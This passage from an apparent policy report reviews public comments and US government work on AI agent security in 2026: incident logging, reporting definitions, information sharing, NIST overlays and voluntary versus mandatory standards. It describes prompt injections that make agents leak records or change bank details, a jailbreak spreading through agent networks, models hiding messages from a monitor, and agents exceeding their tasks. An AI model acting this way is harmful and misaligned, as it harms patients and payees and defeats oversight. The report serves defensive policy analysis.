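Detailed logs create a new store of sensitive material. If the hospital records everything its agent reads, the log will contain a second copy of the 3,000 patients' records. Pustozerova and colleagues also list authentication tokens among the things to record. Someone who stole a log containing working tokens might be able to act as the agent.

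Many companies therefore want AI providers to keep as little as possible. Hayum and colleagues note that "zero data retention", where the provider promises not to store a customer's inputs or outputs, has become a selling point. As a compromise, they propose that providers voluntarily keep metadata and records of agents' behaviour for a minimum period, such as 30 days, under strict access controls and only for managing incidents and risks.

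In the hospital's case, metadata would show how many records the agent opened and where the file went, but not the text of the clinic's letter. It could therefore reveal the leak but not the hidden instruction that caused it. Thirty days may also be too short a time to keep logs. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk systems, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months could pass before anyone recognises a gradual attack.

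Incident reports can also leak information. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who targets a company because the law will require it to publish a report, which may disclose trade secrets. They separate the evidence a company should keep from the smaller part it should release. For public reports, they favour fixed categories over free text, with each category broad enough to contain several cases. An entry such as "Hospital, referral agent, 3,000 records" could identify the hospital to anyone in the business, whereas "healthcare, data disclosed" would protect it but give other hospitals little to learn from.

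An agent that can write to its own log may also be able to change it. The paper therefore calls for tamper-resistant records, and it describes guaranteeing complete and reliable reports as an open research problem.

### What counts as an incident

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the federal definitions of an incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The definitions come from FISMA, the law on federal agencies' information security, and SP 800-61, NIST's guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. Their roundup does not include the companies' reasoning.

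The problem may lie in the wording of the legal definition, which describes an incident as an event that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority". The hospital gave its agent authority to open records and send files, so the leak may not qualify on that basis. But the definition also covers violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies, so the leak would probably count if the hospital has a rule against sending records that a referral doesn't need. The existing definition is therefore more useful than the roundup implies, although it works only where someone has already written a suitable policy.

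Pustozerova and colleagues trace the difficulty to the separate traditions of security and safety. In security work, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders, incident reports need details about the attacker. Reports in safety work, which protects outsiders from the AI system, start from the harm. The EU's duty to report serious incidents follows the safety tradition, so an attacker could take over a high-risk system without triggering the duty if no listed harm followed.

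NIST, NSA and CISA have since written a definition specifically for agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take them, so actions caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor are not the primary cause of a control incident. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't.

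The two definitions give different results for similar events at the hospital:

| Event | Federal cybersecurity definition | October 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the agent send the records | Incident | Not a control incident |
| The agent sends them without instructions from anyone | Disputed, but an incident if it violates a policy | Control incident |
| The agent tries to open the other records, and software refuses | Possibly an incident, as an imminent threat | Probably a near-miss |
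| The agent buys equipment that nobody approved | Incident only if it violates a law or relevant policy | Control incident, if significant |

One event can meet both definitions. The July break-in at Hugging Face probably did, because the agents went beyond their task and also compromised another company's systems.

The October definition clearly covers the authorised agent that reportedly worried Anthropic and Microsoft. Its weakness is that it classifies incidents by cause, which may take weeks to establish. On the first morning, the hospital would know only that 3,000 records had gone to the wrong place. People could also disagree about what counts as "significant", or as an operator's "implicit" (unwritten) policies. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work.

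NIST makes a similar distinction in its own plans. Its *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a May workshop with more than 400 participants, separates updated practices for cyberattacks on AI from recommendations for misuse and malfunction. Those recommendations focus on harm to national security and public safety, so they might offer little to a hospital whose agent misread a request. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists next steps that include updating SP 800-61 and working on how to collect evidence and divide responsibilities between developers, deployers and users.

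### The October practices in outline

The joint guidance contains ten practices in five stages:

1. **Prepare.** Limit what agents can reach, train staff and hold drills.
2. **Detect.** Monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors themselves work.
3. **Respond.** Preserve and analyse evidence, and stop the unwanted activity.
4. **Recover.** Confirm that the agent is contained before letting it resume.
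5. **Report.** Coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote these practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, but a hospital with a referral agent is not the main audience. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes for testing AI models.

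Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel for outsiders to report problems. But all ten practices are voluntary, so the guidance does not require developers to notify a company whose systems an agent has damaged.

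### Where the reports should go

Proposals for sharing information differ in who sees it and what it is for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the May workshop, distinguishes continuous sharing among developers, researchers, governments and civil society from formally notifying a government body. Sharing is meant to help everyone learn and prevent future failures.

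Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a public database of AI vulnerabilities, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. It would resemble CVE, which gives each publicly known software flaw an identifying number. The two organizations also wanted to extend ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI.

CVE already lists flaws in some agents. Pustozerova and colleagues cite entries for Microsoft's Copilot Studio and GitHub Copilot, among others. A database works well for flaws like these, which are in named products with many customers and which the maker can fix. If the hospital's leak came from a faulty email connector, the connector's other customers could look up the flaw and install the update. But if the model misread one doctor's request, there may be no specific flaw to list.

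The Agentic Futures Initiative suggested sharing through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which pass warnings between companies in the same industry. A hospital could quickly alert others to the clinic's malicious letter without publishing it. Banks might use the same agent software, but a warning shared only within healthcare would not reach them. The roundup describes the proposal as cross-sector, which would help if the centers passed warnings to one another.

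Confidential reporting is common in aviation. Pustozerova and colleagues point to an EU regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details, and protects people who report honest mistakes from punishment, a principle called "just culture". They use it to show that a system can require people to report incidents and still treat them fairly. They contrast this with the Biological Weapons Convention, where fear of exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting.

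The aviation model would suit the misread request best because it is useful for explaining how people and machines went wrong together. It would be harder to copy than a database because NIST, unlike airline regulators, can't require reports from the companies that use agents. Removing names may also do little to hide a developer's identity, since only a few developers make the most capable models.

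The Foundation for American Innovation asked CAISI to standardise the format of reports on incidents and near-misses, including attempts that a control blocked and injections that did no damage. A common format could serve any of these reporting schemes. Near-misses are likely to outnumber disasters, so they would give researchers more to learn from. But a company that reported every blocked injection could make the useful cases hard to find, so the format would need a threshold for which near-misses to report.

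### Antitrust law and the sharing of threats

Competing companies may hesitate to exchange information because antitrust law restricts cooperation between them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute told NIST that fear of violating antitrust law could discourage AI developers from working together on weaknesses that affect all their agents. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026.

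The institute wanted NIST to encourage the antitrust agencies to consider a *safe harbour* for work on AI safety and security, a defined set of activities that they would not treat as violations. It also wanted the agencies to update a 2014 policy statement, still in force, which says that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement defines threat information mainly through items such as malicious web addresses and digital fingerprints of harmful files. The institute would add patterns of indirect prompt injection and signs of poisoned training data.

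The update seems the easier request to justify. The text of a malicious letter serves the same purpose as a malicious web address, and sharing it gives a rival no information about prices. A safe harbour for "safety and security" in general could be much wider. Developers might agree to delay a risky kind of agent, which could protect the public and spare the developers from competing to release it first. The filing does not specify where the safe harbour's boundary should lie.

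It also gives no example of a company that withheld a warning because of antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members compete with each other, presented its information-sharing work at the May workshop, so the law has evidently not stopped all such sharing. Clearer rules might still help smaller firms that cannot afford a lawyer's opinion before each exchange.

Another legal gap is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which set up a framework for companies to share threat information with each other and the government. Hayum and colleagues say the Act does not account for records of AI agents' behaviour, and want any renewal to cover them explicitly. Geller (2026) reported in November, in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, that associations of infrastructure operators were urging Congress to renew the law for another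 ten years.

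## What commenters wanted from government

Congress would have to renew the information-sharing law, but most commenters asked for things that NIST could do itself. The most common request in Wallsten and Oh Lam's roundup was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and several trade associations were among those that asked for this. The roundup covers only a small part of the docket, which Cybersecurity Dive reported had comments from more than 930 organisations and individuals.

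Commenters agreed less about how hard the government should press companies to follow the new material, and about who would bear the cost.

### Three frameworks and what they leave out

NIST adapts its publications to new technologies by writing supplements, called *profiles* for frameworks and *overlays* for lists of security controls.

Suppose a federal agency uses an agent that reads contractors' invoices, checks them against purchase orders and prepares the payments. At least three NIST publications would be relevant:

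| Publication | Purpose | Use for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | A process for identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI | Managers decide who answers for the agent and how many errors they will accept |
| SP 800-53 | A catalogue of specific security and privacy controls | Engineers limit which accounts the agent can open and log what it does |
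| SP 800-218A (2024) | Practices for developing generative models securely | The model's developer protects the training data and the finished model from tampering |

*Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, describes gaps in two NIST publications. It says that SP 800-218A covers the model but not how anyone deploys or operates an agent. It also finds gaps in SP 800-53's controls on access, identity, audit and supply chains. The audit controls, for example, assume that an organisation can trace each logged action to a particular user, which is hard when agents create other agents.

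Even so, they want NIST to update these publications rather than start again, and there is a strong practical case for this. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page on its planned AI overlays, says many organisations already apply SP 800-53 and have procedures for checking that the controls work. An overlay would give these organisations a few new things to check, whereas a separate framework would need its own training and audits. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Cybersecurity Coalition made a similar argument, calling agentic AI an evolution of AI rather than a new paradigm.

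NIST's planned overlays would extend an existing framework and inherit its limits. They focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they would do little about the behavioural failures that The Box Commons wanted outside certification to cover.

### Rewriting one access control for an agent

AC-6, the least-privilege control in SP 800-53, covers "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as people, so it already applies to agents in principle. Applying it to them in practice is difficult because organisations have mostly worked out the details with human staff in mind.

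A manager might give a clerk doing the invoice job access to 200 contractors' accounts and review that access once a year. The clerk would open one account at a time and would probably be suspicious if an invoice included a request to change bank details. An agent with the same access could follow a hidden instruction in one invoice and change all 200 contractors' bank details within minutes.

According to NIST, the writers of an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and set parameters, which are the blanks that SP 800-53 leaves for organisations to fill in. NIST has not published an agent version of AC-6, but one might look like this:

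| What the overlay's writers do | For the clerk | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Least privilege | Least privilege, plus the related control on logging privileged actions |
| Modify | Access depends on the clerk's job | Access depends on the current task, covers one contractor's account, and ends with the task |
| Add guidance | Remove access when someone changes jobs | Do not let an agent that reads outside documents change bank details |
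| Set parameters | Review access every year | Review access every month, and whenever the model, tools or instructions change |

None of these changes limits how much the agent may do on its own, and such a limit is the clearest example of something AC-6 leaves out. Two agents could have identical access, but one might prepare a payment and wait for a person to approve it while the other pays 500 invoices overnight. Siskind and colleagues therefore want federal buyers to require "least agency", OWASP's limit on autonomy, which Ericsson also adopted.

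The agent version also takes more work to run. A manager can review a clerk's access in an afternoon, but nobody could set an agent's permissions by hand for each of 500 invoices. Software would have to set them, and someone would have to write and maintain the rules.

### The case for voluntary guidance

Wallsten and Oh Lam list nine groups, most of them trade associations, that urged NIST to keep its guidance voluntary. TechNet, which made the fullest argument, wants NIST to define the results a secure agent should achieve, such as preventing unauthorised tool use and allowing effective rollback, and to let companies choose the methods.

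TechNet argues for security targets rather than prescribed methods because agents are changing quickly. If NIST had prescribed a particular filter in 2025, companies might still be installing it after researchers had shown how to beat it. A target for resisting prompt injection would still apply when methods changed, and NIST could tighten it as defences improved. Companies would also have a reason to measure their security instead of just completing a checklist. Targets can also vary with the stakes, so an agent that drafts marketing copy needn't meet the same standard as one that can change a production database.

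This is a good argument against prescribing designs, but a weaker one for making the guidance voluntary. TechNet and CCIA both cite the model of aviation, where regulators have moved from uniform requirements towards rules based on performance and risk. Those rules are binding, so an aircraft maker may choose how to meet a safety target but must still meet it.

Targets also need reliable tests, and TechNet calls evaluation one of the most underdeveloped areas of agent security. Until testers agree on test conditions, a rule that attackers must succeed less than 1% of the time would mean little. A company might find it easier to show that it has installed a particular control than that it has achieved a particular result.

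CCIA adds that new laws should address only demonstrated gaps, because consumer protection law already covers unfair and deceptive practices. That law could apply to a company that falsely advertised its agent as secure, but it would usually apply after the harm and would not specify what engineers should build.

The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, both trade groups for banks, mostly agreed with TechNet. They asked for voluntary, technology-neutral guidance and for CAISI to bring interested parties together to write a concise set of documents, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026).

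Small banks were more cautious. In its *Letter to NIST Concerning AI Agents* (2026), ICBA, the association of community banks, recommends treating agents as a higher-risk category of AI because they can take actions that affect sensitive data, customers and business operations. It also asks for a "Know Your Agent" approach that lets a bank identify each agent, what it may do and who approved that. For high-risk settings, ICBA wants guidance to emphasise "constrained deployments by default". A small bank that buys an agent from a large vendor may have nobody who can design limits for it, so safe initial settings could be more useful to the bank than the freedom to choose its own.

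### The case for minimum requirements

Siskind and colleagues argue that most agent failures occur because someone gave the agent authority it should never have had. They recommend Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering, a method from Idaho National Laboratory. Engineers start with the outcomes they cannot accept, trace how each could happen, and redesign the system so that outcome can't happen.

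For the invoice agent, an unacceptable outcome might be paying public money into a criminal's account. That could happen if the agent changed a contractor's bank details, paid a contractor who did not exist, or approved its own payment. Engineers could build the agent without the ability to do any of these and assign each function to a separate system.

Siskind and colleagues consider some limits basic enough to require. They want NIST to set minimum engineering requirements in four areas: what an agent has authority to do, how it uses tools, how developers control changes to it, and how operators contain it. Federal agencies would then buy only products that comply. TechNet's warning about rigid mandates applies less to such limits than to a rule prescribing a particular architecture, such as CaMeL. A rule that no agent may approve its own payments, for example, is unlikely to go out of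 date.

The filing also calls for security tests before an agency authorises an agent, and again after significant changes to the model or configuration. Vendors would have to supply a bill of materials, partly so that agencies could avoid models trained on data shaped by Chinese censorship.

Siskind and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best for dangers that someone can name in advance, and they would add monitoring and human oversight for the rest. Their evidence is uneven. They cite the security firm Koi's count of 824 malicious add-ons among about 10,700 (nearly 8%) in a public marketplace for agents, though the title of the cited article gives 341. That danger is relevant to anyone who installs add-ons, but their main example of a state-sponsored backdoor, BRICKSTORM, affected ordinary business infrastructure and not AI agents.

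The voluntary and mandatory proposals overlap in their use of federal purchasing. Siskind and colleagues would make compliance with the requirements a condition of selling to the federal government, but would not impose them on every company that builds an agent. TechNet and CCIA also want the government to use its buying power to favour secure products. TechNet would have agencies weigh a vendor's security record alongside other considerations and avoid depending on a single supplier.

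### Trials under a regulator's supervision

The Competitive Enterprise Institute proposed regulatory sandboxes as a way to avoid writing detailed rules too early. It quoted Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, who warns that a rigid framework would force new products into categories that don't fit them. In a sandbox, a company tries out a product under supervision, so the regulator can see how the product behaves before deciding what to require, and the company can learn what the regulator expects.

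For example, a bank might let an agent settle disputed card charges for 500 customers over six months. The regulator could cap each refund at $100, require a person to review every refusal, and check the records weekly. If customers rarely challenged the agent's decisions but often received the wrong refund, the regulator would know which problem needed a rule. TechNet supports sandboxes for the same reason, arguing that evidence from real use is a better basis for policy than theoretical assumptions.

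A trial of this size would probably miss rare failures. If the agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 cases, and the trial covers 5,000 independent cases, the chance of seeing even one is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

Skilled attackers might also ignore a trial with a $100 cap and wait for the full launch. A sandbox is therefore better for testing everyday use than for testing security, unless the regulator pays people to attack the agent.

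### Credentials for powerful cyber tools

The Foundation for American Innovation proposed controlling who can use an agent's most dangerous abilities. Hacking skills are the main case, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang could both ask an agent to find a flaw in the hospital's software and show that it can be exploited. Refusing everyone would deny the hospital help it needs, but the gang could lie to get past a model that judges requests by their wording.

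Checking the user avoids this problem. The foundation would reserve the most powerful capabilities for people and organisations with attributes such as expertise, good internal controls, and *traceability*, meaning that someone can establish who used the tool. Developers already run such programmes, but the foundation says that each has its own opaque criteria and that approval from one developer does not carry over to another. It wants CAISI to develop a standard framework for credentials. The hospital's security team could then qualify once and use the best tool available, instead of applying separately to every developer.

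*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, makes a related case for federal leadership. It calls Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber important but limited in scope.

Credentials would work only for models that a developer keeps on its own servers or shares with a few partners, because anyone can run a model with downloadable weights. Criminals could also steal a credential or infiltrate an approved company. A thief could use a common credential with several developers, although a common system could also cancel it everywhere at once. Independent researchers find many software flaws, but some of these researchers might fail a test of "internal controls" that a large company would pass easily.

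NIST's request excluded the use of agents for cyberattacks. The foundation connected its proposal to questions about adoption and about adapting controls to a model's capabilities, but the proposal would still have CAISI do much more than provide guidance on keeping agents secure.

### Research on groups of agents

Some commenters wanted CAISI to do research that companies have little reason to do alone. A developer can test its own agents, but it gains less from finding out how they behave among thousands of agents built by competitors. Hayum and colleagues asked CAISI to study such groups and cited several experiments that suggest what can go wrong:

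- Piatti and colleagues had language models share a limited resource, such as fish in a lake. Only two of 15 models managed it sustainably.
- Motwani and colleagues found that models could hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model watched.
- Gu and colleagues placed a jailbreak, an input that defeats a model's safety training, in one agent's memory. In a simulated network of a million agents that met in random pairs, it reached all of them after 27 to 31 rounds.

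The last result is close to the fastest spread possible. If every affected agent passed the jailbreak to one new agent in each round, the number of affected agents would double each time and exceed a million after 20 rounds. Hayum and colleagues note that real networks are less uniform, which could slow or stop the spread. They want CAISI to measure the spread in realistic conditions and test safeguards. They also want CAISI to watch how agents behave on public platforms such as OpenClaw, and to identify when an agent becomes able to keep itself running without a person operating it.

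Siskind and colleagues asked for a national testing capability for agencies that can't run their own test attacks, with the Department of Energy's laboratories as partners. This is a lot to ask of a centre with a budget of $10 million a year. The laboratories could supply some of the staff and computing power, but Congress or another agency would probably have to pay for them.

### Small firms and the cost of a standard

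The App Association (2026), also known as ACT, warned that small developers often lose out because programmes assume they have a large company's computing capacity or administrative staff. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If documenting and testing an agent costs $100,000, that is 10% of annual revenue for a firm that earns $1 million and 0.01% for one that earns $1 billion.

The association draws a comparison with cybersecurity certification for defence suppliers. It cites a February 2026 Reuters report that high costs and a shortage of auditors were leading some small suppliers to reconsider or leave defence work. Suppliers need that certification to win contracts, whereas NIST's guidance on agents would be voluntary, so the warning applies more to what Siskind and colleagues proposed than to NIST's own plans.

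ACT still wants guidance because, it says, uncertainty is one of the main things holding small firms back. It asks for a basic set of practices that most developers could manage, with more demanding ones for riskier uses. An assessment would cover a few simple questions, such as which actions the agent can take, which data it can reach and who oversees it. This resembles TechNet's idea of scaling requirements with risk. It would help small firms with low-risk products, but a three-person company whose agent moves money would still face the more demanding practices.

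The difference between voluntary and mandatory standards would shrink if Wallsten and Oh Lam are right that courts, buyers and insurers turn voluntary standards into requirements. Suppose a 12-person company sells dental clinics an agent that books appointments. The company ignores a NIST profile that recommends limiting access to one patient at a time, and the agent leaks patients' records.

- **Courts.** A patient's lawyer could use the profile as evidence of what a careful company would have done.
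- **Procurement.** A government clinic could write the profile into its next contract and exclude the company.
- **Insurance.** An insurer could ask whether the company follows the profile, then charge more or refuse cover if it doesn't.

In a footnote, CCIA's filing cites a partial precedent for what Wallsten and Oh Lam predict. It is Federal Trade Commission guidance from 2016 on how NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework relates to the commission's data security enforcement. CCIA cites the guidance to argue that existing law is sufficient, but it also shows that a regulator can use a voluntary framework to explain what it expects of companies. This would not necessarily hurt small firms, since a company that had followed the profile could cite that in its defence.

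Wallsten and Oh Lam credit only ACT with raising competition directly, but TechNet raised a concern similar to their own about one company's design becoming the default. It warned of "pay to play" schemes for identifying agents, in which developers would have to buy certifications, pay licence fees or join a private registry. Small firms and open-source projects might not be able to afford this, and customers could end up dependent on a few suppliers. TechNet also wanted safeguards to prevent companies that run internet infrastructure from blocking unidentified agents by default or charging them for access.

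An open standard reduces this danger because nobody has to pay a rival for permission to use it. A company whose products already match the standard still has an advantage, because its competitors have to rebuild theirs. Specifying outcomes rather than designs, as TechNet prefers, would also help, although agents that need to recognise each other must share some technical format.

### What the government did in 2026

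CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, while NIST was still accepting comments, so the comments filed in March could not have prompted it. According to the National Law Review, the initiative promotes American leadership in international standards bodies and open-source protocols that let agents work together. This fits TechNet's request for open standards. The article also interprets the initiative as a bet that American-led protocols will give American companies influence over how agents develop worldwide. On that reading, the country would benefit abroad from the same advantage that Wallsten and Oh Lam fear one firm could gain at home. According to the law firm Pillsbury, CAISI also announced listening sessions on what prevents companies in finance and other sectors from adopting AI.

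NIST was already working on the overlays that many commenters requested. In August 2025, it published a concept paper proposing five, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. It aimed to release the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In January 2026, it released *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, an outline for predictive AI, such as systems that score credit applications.

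By early December 2026, the project's page still listed no draft of either agent overlay. The project had changed its name in October, and the page is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Siskind and colleagues had warned in March that federal agencies were already deploying agents, and asked for interim guidance for those that couldn't wait. NIST published other material on agents, including its draft list of attacks and the October practices on incidents, but neither covers how an agency should change a control such as AC-6.

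The White House set up something closer to the Foundation for American Innovation's proposal. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, asks developers to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before their planned release to other partners, according to MeriTalk. Submission is voluntary. The order also creates a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities and a group of "trusted partners" who can get early access to frontier models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Early access to a new model differs from a lasting credential that every developer accepts. One policy proposal on that page calls for published criteria for choosing the partners, which echoes the foundation's complaint about developers' own programmes.

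Outsiders may also learn less from government tests than commenters had hoped. On June 26, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. If CAISI stops publishing, companies will not be able to use its findings to choose models for their agents, and other testers will not be able to check or repeat its work.

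In August, senators including Kirsten Gillibrand asked the administration to work with Congress on a law, arguing that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models needs a basis in statute (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). MeriTalk quotes the senators' concern that companies might switch to Chinese or other foreign models if a secretive government process could suddenly cut off access to American ones. The senators thought unclear rules could hold back American companies, while TechNet had been concerned about rigid ones. The senators were not asking for the requirements that Siskind and colleagues wanted for agents, since their letter was about models in general and a statute could still leave testing voluntary.

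By September, OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill at the time. A company of OpenAI's size can afford to meet such requirements far more easily than most of ACT's members can, so its support is little evidence that small developers could comply.
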